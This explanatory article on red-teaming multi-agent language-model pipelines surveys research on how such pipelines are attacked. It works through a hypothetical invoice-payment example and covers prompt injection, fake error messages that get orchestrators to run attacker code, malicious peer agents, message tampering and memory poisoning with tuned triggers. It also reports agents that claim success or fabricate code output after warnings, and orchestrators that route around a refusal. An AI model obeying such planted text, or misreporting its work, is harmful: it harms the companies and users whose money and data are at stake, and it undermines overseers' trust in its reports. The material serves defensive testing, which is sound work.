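# Red-teaming multi-agent language-model pipelines

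## From testing one model to testing a pipeline of agents

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to learn how it fails. For language models, it has mostly meant a person or a program sending prompts to one model and judging the replies. Developers now also build multi-agent pipelines, in which several language models with separate roles and tools pass work to one another, and the last of them may send an email, change a database or pay a bill. Red-teaming a pipeline means attacking the assembled system and checking what it finally does. An attacker's text can enter through an agent with few permissions and take effect through another that never saw it, so each model's replies can look fine when read separately.

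### Agents, tools and handoffs

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role, instructions and usually some tools, and connects its output to an action or to the input of another agent. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a web search or a bank transfer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent's core loop in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Software prompts the model, finds a function call in the output, runs the function and puts the result into the next prompt, so the model reads whatever the tool returns. Permissions determine which tools an agent may use and on which data.

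A pipeline is two or more agents connected by messages, shared memory or delegated tasks, together with their tools and permissions. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task and assigns the parts to the others. A handoff is the passing of a task, message or result from one agent to another. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a deployed pipeline, the research feature of its assistant Claude. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan to memory, since a long job can overflow its context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). It then creates subagents, each with its own instructions, tools and context window. They search in parallel and condense what they find, and the lead agent uses the condensed findings to decide whether to search further. A separate agent adds the citations at the end. Anthropic's engineers noticed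 that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change the subagents' behaviour. These effects arose without an attacker, and they are a reason not to rely on testing each agent alone and adding up the results.

A system can call a model many times without being multi-agent. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of 197 works on multi-agent security, requires at least two participants that others can address separately and whose outputs can affect one another. Four agents that all run on the same model can therefore form a multi-agent system. A single agent that samples ten answers and keeps the best, or that plans, criticises and verifies its own draft before replying, is still one agent. Its failures are not evidence about what happens when agents rely on what other agents tell them.

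### Prompt injection

Developers usually put their own instructions and outside material into a single prompt. A recruiter's software might tell a model to score a CV against a job's requirements, then append the CV. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve the application, the model may comply. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection is an older attack that inserts commands into a database through something like a form field. Programmers can prevent it because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such division and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Filters, training and markers around outside text make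 a successful prompt injection less likely, but David C thinks it very possible that no measure will ever rule it out.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who enters instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output, and doesn't need to interact with the application. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect attack is often the user.

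Tools make attacks more dangerous, because an attacker who steers the model can use whatever the model can call. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges gets it to act on their behalf. David C considers language models to be deputies of this kind and thinks the problem can't be fully fixed. He also passes on a design rule that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose material it is processing. Under this rule, an agent that reads strangers' email should have no access to payments.

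### Testing one model

Model-level red-teaming is the search for inputs that make one model produce output it should have refused or avoided. People do this by hand, in conversation with the model. In the automated version NIST describes, an attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and a judge classifies each answer as harmful or not. The judge's verdicts can serve as a reward for training the attacker, and the procedure requires only query access to each model. Some attacks run over several turns, starting with innocent questions and working towards the forbidden one. Because the result depends only on prompts and replies, a tester can easily repeat the exercise on another model.

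Tests that check only a model's text also miss what an agent does with its tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that answers politely while sending data out through a tool call. It would pass a test for harmful text but fail one for harmful actions. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue more broadly that the field has focused on flaws in individual models and neglected the systems around them. They want red-teaming to run from the first idea for a product to its retirement, and to ask whether the product needs AI at all. Pipeline red-teaming has a narrower scope, taking the system as built and judging it by its final effect.

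The term "red-teaming" goes back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with red pieces for the enemy, which the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Majumdar and colleagues trace the practice from there to the US National Security Agency, whose red teams began testing classified systems in the 1980s, and then to language models, where it became widely known after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Attacks that spread from agent to agent drew researchers' attention in 2024. *Agent Smith* (2024) simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs, and one doctored image in one agent's memory was enough to compromise almost all of them. Later that year, in *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built a prompt that copied itself from agent to agent and made a document reader, a database agent and a coding agent steal data together. These demonstrations used LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5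 Turbo, which have long been superseded, so their success rates are no guide to current systems. But they showed that an agent with no contact with the outside world can still receive an attack from another agent.

### The invoice pipeline

A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through four agents. All four can read and write a shared notebook, which serves as the pipeline's memory.

| Agent | Task | Outside material it reads | Most serious thing it can do |
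|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Takes the user's request and assigns the parts | The request | Give work to the other agents |
| Reader | Opens emails and web pages and summarises them | Emails, web pages | Write a false note |
| Checker | Compares invoices with the company's orders | None | Approve an invoice |
| Payer | Pays approved invoices | None | Transfer money |

On paper the design respects the rule about privileges. The agent that reads strangers' email cannot pay anyone.

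A user asks the Planner to settle the week's invoices. One email in the mailbox comes from an attacker posing as a regular supplier, and contains a bill for 4,800 euros for goods that the company did order. Below the bill, in text that a person would overlook, the attacker has instructed any model reading the message to record a new bank account for this supplier and note that the accounts department has confirmed the change.

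The Reader opens the email and summarizes it in the notebook, listing the supplier, amount, order number and new account, and marking the account as confirmed. The note is short and contains nothing offensive or odd. The Planner finds an invoice ready for checking and assigns it to the Checker. The supplier, amount and order number match the company's records, and the notebook lists the new account as confirmed, so the Checker approves the invoice. The Payer receives the approved invoice from the Checker, whose job is to approve invoices, and transfers the money to the account in the note.

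Nobody at the company authorised a payment to that account. Yet the Planner was entitled to assign the check, the Checker had an invoice that matched an order, and the Payer had a valid approval. The Reader made the clear mistake when it recorded a stranger's claim as a company fact, and a person would notice this only by comparing the note with the email. After that first handoff, the other agents received the claim without its source. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe this loss of context in general terms. They write that agents further down a chain lack the context of those further up, and that a human supervisor may see each agent's tool calls without seeing the combined sequence. They drew up their list of threats with a generative model and had an expert review it, so this is a plausible argument about design, but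 it does not measure how often context is lost in this way.

A component test, which examines one part of the pipeline by itself, could catch the Reader's mistake. The tester would give the Reader poisoned emails and compare its notes with the originals. But the rest of the pipeline determines whether the mistake leads to a payment. If the payment tool blocked payments to any account missing from a separately kept register of suppliers, the same false note would cost the company nothing. Without the register, a Reader that makes the mistake once in fifty poisoned emails (again an illustrative figure) may be too risky to use.

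### From the attacker's position to the final effect

Yang and colleagues' unit of analysis is the path from the attacker's position, through the interactions between agents, to a failure of the whole system. In the invoice case, the attacker is an outsider, and the entry point, where their content first gets into the pipeline, is the email that the Reader opens. The influence then passes through the notebook to the Checker and with the approval to the Payer, and it ends in an unauthorised transfer. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' running example, trusted agents relay external content to an agent that can run code or send email. The input may be permissible, the intermediate task reasonable and the last request valid coming from its immediate sender. The violation becomes clear when someone traces where the instruction came from and what authority it had. A breach of authority along a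 chain of delegation is one of seven kinds of system-level failure in their scheme.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, describe a case similar to the invoice example in a six-agent pipeline for analysing financial documents. A tool's output contains an instruction to approve all requests. The compliance agent reads it and issues a tainted approval, which the orchestrator trusts and forwards without rechecking. A single agent can obey a poisoned tool result just as easily, but it takes a second agent for an approval to go unchecked because of who sent it. Paul and Nandy's claim that this pattern cannot occur with a single model is therefore right only about the second half. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a failure, and a failed pipeline run alone is not enough to tell which one applies.

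Paul and Nandy also compared 14 attack methods, using 50 attack texts for each. Direct injection by the user pushed the targeted agent outside its permitted scope in 19% of attempts, and indirect injection through tool outputs did so in 43%. The difference is consistent with the worry about outsiders, but the rates themselves deserve little weight today because the models date from 2024, the set of attack texts was fixed, and the figure for each method is the highest among three models. The rates also measure only whether an agent exceeded its role, which in the invoice pipeline is closer to the Reader writing a false note than to the payment being made.

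Where a path begins depends on who the attacker is. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions, which look like this in the invoice pipeline:

- An outside party controls content or services beyond the pipeline, like the sender of the poisoned email or the owner of a web page that the Reader opens.
- A user acts through the normal interface. An employee might ask the Planner for a payment that the employee has no right to order.
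- A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, for instance because the company rents its Checker from a vendor who has tampered with it.
- An infrastructure attacker controls something that the agents share, such as the notebook, the message router or the monitoring service. The coordinator belongs here too, so an attacker who controls the Planner falls into this group, although the Planner is itself an agent.

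An attacker's position is where they start, though their influence may spread far beyond it. Once the Reader has written the false note, the notebook contains the attacker's content, but the attacker is still an outsider who cannot edit the notebook at will. A tester who types a false entry directly into the notebook is therefore assuming an attacker inside the infrastructure. If the Payer then pays, the tester has learned how the Payer responds to that entry, but not whether an email could have produced it.

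Two attackers in the same position can also differ considerably in power. One outsider may be able to send only a single email, while another runs a website that the Reader visits every morning. Yang and colleagues therefore want a threat model, which states what attacker a test assumes, to specify what the attacker can control and how persistently, and which property of the system is being protected. For the invoice pipeline, the attacker might be an outsider who can send one email and sees no reply, and the protected property might be that money goes only to accounts the company has approved.

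## Entry from outside: malicious users and poisoned content

An attacker without access to a pipeline's internals can reach it in two ways. A malicious user sends a request through the normal interface, and the orchestrator reads it first. An outside party writes an email, a web page or a file and waits for an agent to open it. In both cases, agents then split, shorten or reword the text as they hand it off to one another, which can help the attack or stop it.

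### A request that the orchestrator splits

Suppose the company in the invoice example requires a manager's signature for any transfer above 5,000 euros, and the Payer's tool enforces the limit. An employee asks the Planner to settle a 12,000-euro invoice today in three equal instalments. The Planner writes three tasks of 4,000 euros each. The Checker finds that each instalment belongs to a genuine order, the Payer's tool accepts each transfer, and 12,000 euros leave the company without a signature. The employee needed to know the signature rule but nothing about the agents. Only the Planner received the whole request, and it did not include in the tasks that the three transfers were parts of one payment.

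*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind in 14 scenarios from finance, information security and human resources. The attacker is an ordinary employee or contractor who sends one request and does nothing more. In one scenario, the employee asks for a continuous feed of customer account data to a cloud dashboard so board members can see live figures on their own devices. The orchestrator plans three steps: extracting the records, reformatting them and publishing them with an external refresh. Each step is routine for the agent that receives it, but together they put personal data in an outside workspace without the agreement that company policy requires.

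The researchers worried that their own knowledge of the filters would shape the wording, so they had a language model write the requests. Each request had to sound like ordinary business, be 15 to 60 words long and avoid 16 suspicious terms such as "hack". The same model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, then acted as orchestrator and divided each request into three subtasks. Two safety classifiers, small models trained to flag harmful text, screened the request and every subtask. One language model scored the whole plan against company policy, and another had to judge the plan unsafe and cite the clause it broke. Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) met all the conditions for a successful attack.

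The study tested only planning. Prompted models stood in for the agents and no data left any system, so the 71% measures how often the orchestrator produced a forbidden plan, and nobody yet knows how many of those plans a live pipeline would carry out. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as orchestrator, the rate fell to 36%, partly because that model produced a usable plan in only nine scenarios. Ahad and colleagues infer that better planners are easier to exploit in this way. Two models and 14 scenarios are weak evidence for a trend, but the mechanism is plausible because the attack needs an orchestrator that can work out the steps by itself.

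They also claim that no improvement to a classifier of single subtasks could close the gap, because the violation exists only in the whole plan. Their own results count against this. A language model scored each subtask separately against the policy, and in 12 of the 14 scenarios at least one subtask scored at least 4 out of 5, the threshold for counting a whole plan as a violation. The suspicious subtask was usually the last one, which sends the data out. The two screening classifiers missed it, probably because they are designed to detect toxic or dangerous language and don't take a company's data rules into account. According to the abstract, every subtask passed six families of classifier, but a third classifier, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42. It also flagged 7 of 24 harmless subtasks, so it barely distinguished between the two groups.

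The paper's proposed defence combines rules that track where data flows with a model that reads the complete plan before any agent starts work. It caught all ten attacks, but it could not have missed any, because an attack counted as successful only if the same model had labelled the plan unsafe. It also allowed all eight harmless plans, which is better evidence, though the sample is small.

### Two harmless halves

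Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested the effect of combination more directly, with a stronger attacker who writes the user's query and has also hidden text in the instructions of one third-party agent. In the invoice pipeline, the vendor of a rented Checker might add an instruction to approve any invoice with a certain suffix in its reference, and an employee working with the vendor would put that suffix in a request. The suffix has no special meaning to the other agents. The attack comes only partly from outside, because it combines Yang and colleagues' user attacker with their member attacker.

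A client agent splits the query into segments and sends each one to another agent. The attack can work only if the segment containing the trigger phrase reaches the tampered agent. Arif and colleagues simulated this routing with a formula in which a segment about an account reaches the tampered agent with probability α, or α + ρ if it contains the trigger, up to a maximum of 1. They then ran the system with neither the trigger nor the hidden text, with each alone, and with both. Yang and colleagues single out this comparison because it can separate the effect of the combination from the effect of either part.

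With both halves present, the attack succeeded in 23 to 33% of runs on average, depending on the model, and in 60 to 65% after an automated search for better placements. The models were small (Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B), and success meant that a marker word appeared in the tampered agent's output, so the rates measure activation, not harm. The search could also raise ρ directly, whereas a real attacker would have to find wording that sends the segment to the right agent. Arif and colleagues report almost no activations with only one half present, but their results table appears to show that the hidden text alone produced activations in up to half of the runs in some configurations.

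### A file that asks to be run

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied an outside attacker who controls one web page or file and cannot prompt the system directly. All the agents are honest. The simplest version of the attack runs as follows:

1. The user asks the system to show the contents of a file, such as a saved email attachment.
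2. The orchestrator gives the task to the agent that reads files.
3. The file contains a fake error message, according to which the agent lacks permission and someone must run the file as a program in order to read it. The attacker's code comes after the message.
4. The reading agent returns the message as the result of its attempt.
5. The orchestrator takes it for a genuine status report, looks for another way to finish the task and tells the code-running agent to run the file.
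6. The code opens a connection through which the attacker can send commands to the machine.

Agents exchange both content and information about the state of the work, such as error messages and progress reports. The orchestrator uses this information to choose the next step, and the attack disguises content as a status report. The attack exploits a useful behavior, because tools fail often in ordinary use and an orchestrator that ignored errors would finish fewer tasks. The attacker needs a rough idea of which agents exist. The researchers adapted their instructions to each framework, and one version named the agent that should run the code.

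They tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. CrewAI ran only with the OpenAI models. To count successes, they changed the code-running agent so that it wrote a marker to a file and stopped instead of running the attacker's code. They ran each variant ten times.

When a web page directed the agents to download a malicious file, the attack succeeded in 45 to 64% of runs, averaged over models. The range is approximate because the paper seems to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files. Rates for individual combinations of framework and model ranged from 2%, for MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash, to 100%, for one AutoGen orchestrator with GPT-4o-mini. When the page itself contained both the fake error and the code, AutoGen's rate was only about 20%. A screenshot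 of the malicious page, with no machine-readable text, still worked about a third of the time. Theft of personal data succeeded less often than code execution. With GPT-4o throughout, CrewAI sent the data to the attacker in 27% of web attacks and ran the code in 62%. Triedman and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra steps that theft requires.

These models are long out of date, but it is still useful to compare how they handled direct requests and the web page attack. When the user openly asked for the malicious code to be run, systems with GPT-4o refused in 72% of attempts and never ran it. When the attack came through the web page, they ran the code in 58 to 90% of attempts, depending on the framework and orchestrator. Three older templates for indirect prompt injection succeeded in at most 1% of attempts. The fake error fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection,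 because it is an instruction planted in something an agent reads, although the researchers conclude that their attack is a different kind of threat. The results show that an attack written for the orchestrator can succeed where generic ones fail, so a tester who tries only generic attacks may wrongly call a pipeline safe.

### Later tests of the same weakness

The security firm Trail of Bits released demonstrations of this kind of hijacking with *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (July 2025). They confirm that the mechanism works but don't establish how often. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025) tested two frameworks from the original study with 65 adversarial prompts each, and found that AutoGen refused 52.3% of them and CrewAI 30.8%. The paper counted partial compliance as a successful attack, and some models appeared to comply but fabricated the output of code they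 had never run. Its rates therefore can't replace checking what the system did.

Malla and Siby (2026) ran the closest test on recent models in *From Monoliths to Swarms*. They built a team of seven agents on CrewAI and gave the attacker control of web content only. In one attack, the user asks the team to buy a product and to look online for a fix if anything goes wrong. The shop returns an error at checkout. The research agent finds the attacker's forum post, which recommends saving the session data (the codes that keep a user logged in) to a file and uploading it to a validation service, which belongs to the attacker. The file agent receives what looks like a technical chore and uploads the file.

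| Model | Runs in which the team leaked the session data |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% |

Each rate covers 36 runs, of which 12 had extra safety instructions and 12 had a planning step. The result is not a strict replication, because the attack aimed to steal session data rather than run code, and the user had told the agents to apply fixes from the web. A single agent with the same tools also leaked the data, more or less often depending on the model. Even so, fake fixes for errors worked on models released well over a year after GPT-4o.

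Malla and Siby also showed how an attacker can learn about a pipeline from outside. A fake review site asks the visiting agent to register and state its role. A second site, which another agent has to visit, uses that role to demand that this second agent hand a task back to the first agent. The two agents end up waiting for each other and the run crashes. This happened in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 never went on to the second site and usually warned the user, but without the extra safety instructions it had already disclosed its role in every run. A threat model that assumes outsiders know nothing about the pipeline may therefore stop being valid once an agent visits a malicious page.

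### Why an attack can fail after the first reader

An attack may fail because the agent never reads the malicious text. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), a user asks a single agent about the week's meetings. When the calendar tool returned the malicious instruction, the agent obeyed it. When the instruction was in the contact list instead, the agent answered from the calendar and never opened the list, so that run doesn't show whether it would have resisted. Malla and Siby therefore recorded in each run whether the agents had loaded the malicious text. In the session-data attack, GPT-5.2 leaked data in 61% of all runs, including single-agent runs, but in 77% of the runs in which it had loaded the forum post.

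Summaries can remove an attack by accident. If the Reader in the invoice pipeline records only the supplier, amount and order number, the new bank account never reaches the Checker, even if the Reader accepted it as genuine. Some of Malla and Siby's attacks failed because an agent summarised the forum post without opening its text. Lee and Tiwari built this limit into a control condition for their self-copying prompt, where the first agent repeats the attacker's instruction to the second, but nothing tells the second to pass it on. Summaries can also help an attacker by removing the grounds for suspicion. In another of Malla and Siby's attacks, an email asks the user to look at a product link, which leads to a fake Amazon login page. By the third handoff, the task is just to enter the Amazon password, and the agent that holds the passwords has never seen the email.

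The framework partly determines what text gets passed on in a handoff. According to Nguyen and colleagues, AutoGen's agents converse in ordinary language, LangGraph passes a shared state from step to step, and CrewAI relies on task descriptions that should match the scope of the work. An instruction that stays visible in a conversation may be left out of a short task description. The text also has to reach an agent with the right tool. Of 26 failed session-data attacks on the GPT-based teams, 22 failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool the team had. Counting these as successful defences would be a mistake, because a clearer description of the agents' roles might make the attack work.

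Role instructions written to defend against an attack can stop it, but how well they work varies by model. When Malla and Siby told each agent to ignore directives in web content, the rate of crashes from circular handoffs fell from 100% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 83% to 67% for GPT-5.2.

A later agent's refusal may not stop an attack, because the orchestrator may try to work around it. In an AutoGen run that Triedman and colleagues describe, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment saying not to run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings next to the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run. A tester who stopped at the refusal or the warning would have recorded these runs as safe.

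### Listing the entry points

To find where outsiders can enter, a tester can start from a data-flow diagram, a drawing of the agents, tools, data stores and outside parties, with an arrow for everything that passes between them. Each arrow that carries text from outside the company, or from a user, is a possible entry point. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, places hidden instructions in emails, web pages, documents, chat messages, calendar events, financial interfaces and social media, and its list is a useful check for missing arrows. For the invoice pipeline, the list might look like this:

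| Entry point | Who can write there | First reader | What the attacker must know | What may get lost next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | An employee | Planner | The company's payment rules | The link between the subtasks |
| Email or attachment | Anyone with the address | Reader | A real supplier and order | The sender and the original wording |
| Web page | Its owner, or anyone who can post on it | Reader | Which pages the Reader visits | The site and the original wording |
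| Product description in an order | A supplier, if suppliers fill it in | Checker | Which fields the Checker reads | The fact that a supplier wrote it |
| Bank's reply to a transfer | Possibly the payee or the payee's bank | Payer | Which text the bank passes on | Nothing, since the Payer reads it directly |

The last two rows are easy to overlook because the Checker and the Payer open no emails or web pages. But an order record may contain text that a supplier wrote, and a payment tool returns messages. If a bank's reply contained a false error telling the Payer to send the money again to another account, the attack would reach the agent with the most dangerous permission without passing through the Reader or the Checker. Whether this is possible depends on the bank's software, which the tester can inspect before writing any attack.

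The list of entry points should cover everything a tool can open, including material the user's task never mentions. In one of Triedman and colleagues' runs, the user asked AutoGen to describe a harmless file. The system described it, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it. If the Reader can search the whole mailbox, an email from last year is also an entry point.

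An attack can also combine two entry points. For example, an email might define a code word that has no effect until an employee uses it in a request. The tester can run the pipeline with the email alone, the request alone, both and neither, the same four conditions used for the conjunctive attacks. The table omits the shared notebook because an outsider's text reaches the notebook only through an agent, usually the Reader.

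## Entry from inside: compromised agents, messages and shared memory

An attacker who controls something inside the pipeline doesn't need to get past the first reader. Researchers have tested attackers who control an agent, alter the messages an agent receives, or write to the memory that agents share. These positions represent different real events and require very different amounts of access. Shared memory has two rows in the table because breaking into a database is much harder than saying something the system will save.

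| What the attacker can do | Real event it stands for | Example in the invoice pipeline | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control an agent | A vendor or an insider tampers with an agent | The rented Checker approves its vendor's false invoices | High if the company builds its own agents, low if it installs strangers' agents |
| Alter messages to an agent | Someone breaks into the channel or the message router | The approval reaches the Payer with a different bank account | High |
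| Write to memory directly | Someone breaks into the database | A new bank account appears in the notebook | High |
| Get words saved to memory | A user says something that the system stores | An employee mentions that a supplier has changed banks | Low, since ordinary use is enough |

### An agent that the attacker controls

If the rented Checker runs on its vendor's servers, the company may never see the Checker's instructions. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who publishes a malicious agent as a helpful tool. The developer writes the agent's instructions and can choose a model that rarely refuses. If a company installs agents from public repositories, the attacker doesn't need to break in. If a company builds all its own agents, the attacker would first need a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

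The damage then depends on whether the other agents do what the malicious one asks. They probably will, because an agent's instructions usually tell it to carry out tasks that other agents send, so a request from a peer looks more normal than a command inside a document. A peer may also pass on a request in neutral words, without the urgency that can make a model suspicious. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that safety training has dealt mainly with requests from people, which is plausible, but they didn't examine how any model was trained.

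The researchers compared how 18 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, responded to the same malicious command when it came from different sources. The command told an agent with terminal access to unpack malware and run it. In the direct condition, the user sent the command. In the retrieval condition, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent looked up a document containing the command in tiny white text on a white background. In the peer condition, the agent that read the document had no terminal and had to ask a second agent to run the command.

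| Source of the command | Models that ran the malware at least once | Pairs of model and prompt that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 |

The middle column counts a model as vulnerable if the attack succeeded even once in as many as 18 runs, with six versions of the prompt and up to three runs of each. The right-hand column comes from the detailed results for each prompt, where the rate for peers is only modestly higher than for users, at 81% to 74%. The difference was larger among the cautious models. Claude Opus 4 ran the malware for one of the six prompts when it came from a document, two when it came from a user and five when it came from a peer. Llama 4 refused every prompt from users and documents but ran the malware for four from a peer. Some models that obeyed the user every time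 obeyed a peer slightly less often.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that only trust between agents could explain the difference, but the wording also changed. Users and documents delivered the command inside an insistent message, with capital letters, odd spellings or orders not to ask for permission, while the first agent passed on the bare command. A model that refused the insistent version and ran the bare one may have been reacting to the tone. The second agent's instructions also told it that other agents would call on it. A cleaner test would send the bare command from all three sources and keep the role instructions the same.

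Lupinacci and colleagues ran a smaller test with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in which the agent's tool could only ping an address, that is, check whether a computer there responds. Users and documents could still get the malware to run by adding a command after the address, but the attack through a peer failed with all three models because the second agent took only the address from the request. The insistent wording may have made models more cautious in the main test, but it seems to have helped the attacker in this one. The peer attack worked again when the tool was a file-search program that can start other programs. How readily an agent obeys a peer therefore depends on the tool as well as the model, so a tester should use the real tools.

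Both agents in these tests were honest, and the attacker was an outsider who had poisoned a document. The results therefore cover only the last step of an attack by a malicious agent, in which another agent receives its request. A malicious agent could also argue, try again after a refusal or wait for a better moment.

### A message changed on the way

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, attack the messages between agents rather than the agents themselves. In their Agent-in-the-Middle attack, the attacker can read and change every message sent to one agent, the victim. The attacker knows the task but not which models the agents use or how they are connected. A language model on the attacker's side reads each intercepted message, assesses how far its previous instruction has advanced the attack, and writes a new instruction that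 suits the victim's role. The victim's answer goes to the other agents as usual, so they receive a genuine message from a legitimate agent.

The researchers tested teams of GPT-4o agents on multiple-choice questions and programming problems. In some tests, the attacker wanted the team to shift its answer by four letters, so that B became F. In others, the aim was to add a function to the team's code that scanned the names of the user's files, or to make the team refuse the task. They arranged the agents in four ways:

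- In a chain, three agents spoke in order and the last one gave the answer.
- In a tree, two pairs of agents each reported to a parent, and the two parents settled the answer.
- In the complete structure, three agents could all talk to one another, and a separate judge drew the conclusion.
- In the random structure, four agents had connections that changed with each question.

With the AutoGen framework, the attack succeeded at these rates:

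| Structure | Shifted answer, biology questions | Extra function, HumanEval programming problems | Refusal, biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

The structure mattered most for the shifted answers. An honest agent can easily notice a shifted letter because it is never one of the four choices. An extra function leaves the program working, so the other agents have little reason to object. He et al. conclude that chains are the most vulnerable and that discussion between agents offers some protection.

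The researchers' further tests weaken this conclusion. In the complete structure, the victim was the second of three speakers. When they attacked the third instead, the rate of shifted answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the chain's rate. In the tree, attacking a parent instead of one of the agents below it raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. Discussion may have helped only because honest agents spoke after the victim. The tree also had six agents and the chain three, so size could have contributed. For the other framework, Camel, two of the paper's tables give conflicting results on whether the tree or the complete structure did better. The rates also depend on how persuasive the attack prompt is. The least persuasive of the three tested shifted only 13.6% of answers in AutoGen's complete structure.

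He and colleagues also attacked two ready-made systems for writing software, in which agents play the staff of a company. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the extra function appeared in 76 to 100% of cases, depending on which agent was attacked and the set of problems. In ChatDev, attacks on the chief executive and chief product officer never worked, while attacks on the chief technology officer worked in 45 to 56% of cases and attacks on the programmer in 60 to 69%. Only the technology officer and the programmer take part in writing code, and ChatDev fixes the goal and expected output of each phase, so an agent has little room to pass on an attacker's instruction.

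The assumption about access is strong. He et al. point to agents on separate servers, whose traffic an eavesdropper might reach, but their attacker has to change the messages as well as read them. Encryption that also verifies messages, which is standard on the web, prevents this for someone who has tapped only the network. The attacker would have to break into a message router or a machine that handles the decrypted text. If all the agents run inside one program, there may be no network traffic to attack.

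An attacker with that much access may have an easier option than persuading a model. In the invoice pipeline, they could change the account number in the approval on its way to the Payer. A test of this would examine whether the payment tool checks accounts. The Agent-in-the-Middle attack is more useful for testing pipelines whose agents converse in free text, where the attacker needs the victim to persuade the other agents.

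### Words that the system saves

An attacker must break in to write directly to memory, but many systems also save what users tell them. In a typical memory system, a model picks out facts that seem worth keeping, rewrites them and stores them as short entries. When a later query arrives, the system turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the entries whose embeddings are closest. Planting a false claim in a conversation therefore works only if the claim is stored, is retrieved for a later query and influences what the agent does.

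Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured all of these steps in *MemPoison*. They consider direct database access impractical for an attacker who can only talk to an agent, and their attacker needs only one conversational turn. They point out that when one assistant serves a whole workplace chat channel, any member's message can shape its later answers to colleagues. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker has to plant the claim in something the victim's own agent will read.

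The attack ties a false claim to a trigger, a short phrase that will later bring the claim back. Wang and colleagues write the two as one coherent statement, so that the memory system doesn't store them separately or drop the trigger as noise. A program tunes the trigger to look like a name, because models tend to keep names intact when they rewrite text. It also adjusts the trigger so that queries containing it have embeddings close to the poisoned entry and far from ordinary ones. The researchers tested this on a personal assistant that already had 2,000 legitimate entries. With the memory system Mem0, the results were as follows:

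| Attack | Stored | Retrieved first | Agent followed the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim without a trigger | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger and claim merely placed side by side | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentPoison, an older attack | 57% | 3% | 2% |
| MINJA, an older attack | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 98% | 98% | 95% |

In the first row, nearly every claim entered memory but none was retrieved, so counting stored entries as successful attacks would be misleading. AgentPoison succeeded in 72% of cases when the system stored text word for word, so it lost most of its effect when a model selected and rewrote the entries. On six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the agent followed MemPoison's claim in 82 to 89% of cases.

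All of these retrieval and success rates come from queries that contain the trigger. An attacker also has to get the trigger into someone's query, for instance by hiding it in a document that a colleague asks the assistant to summarise. Wang and colleagues describe such routes, but their main rates don't account for the chance that a route fails. In the invoice pipeline, a supplier's name might serve as a natural trigger, but the notebook's other entries about that supplier could then be retrieved instead of the false one.

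### What existing memories do to the attack

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied this competition in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. Their agent answers questions about patients' records, and all the hospital's staff share its memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions containing a false note that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. The attack succeeds if a later question about the first patient returns the second patient's data.

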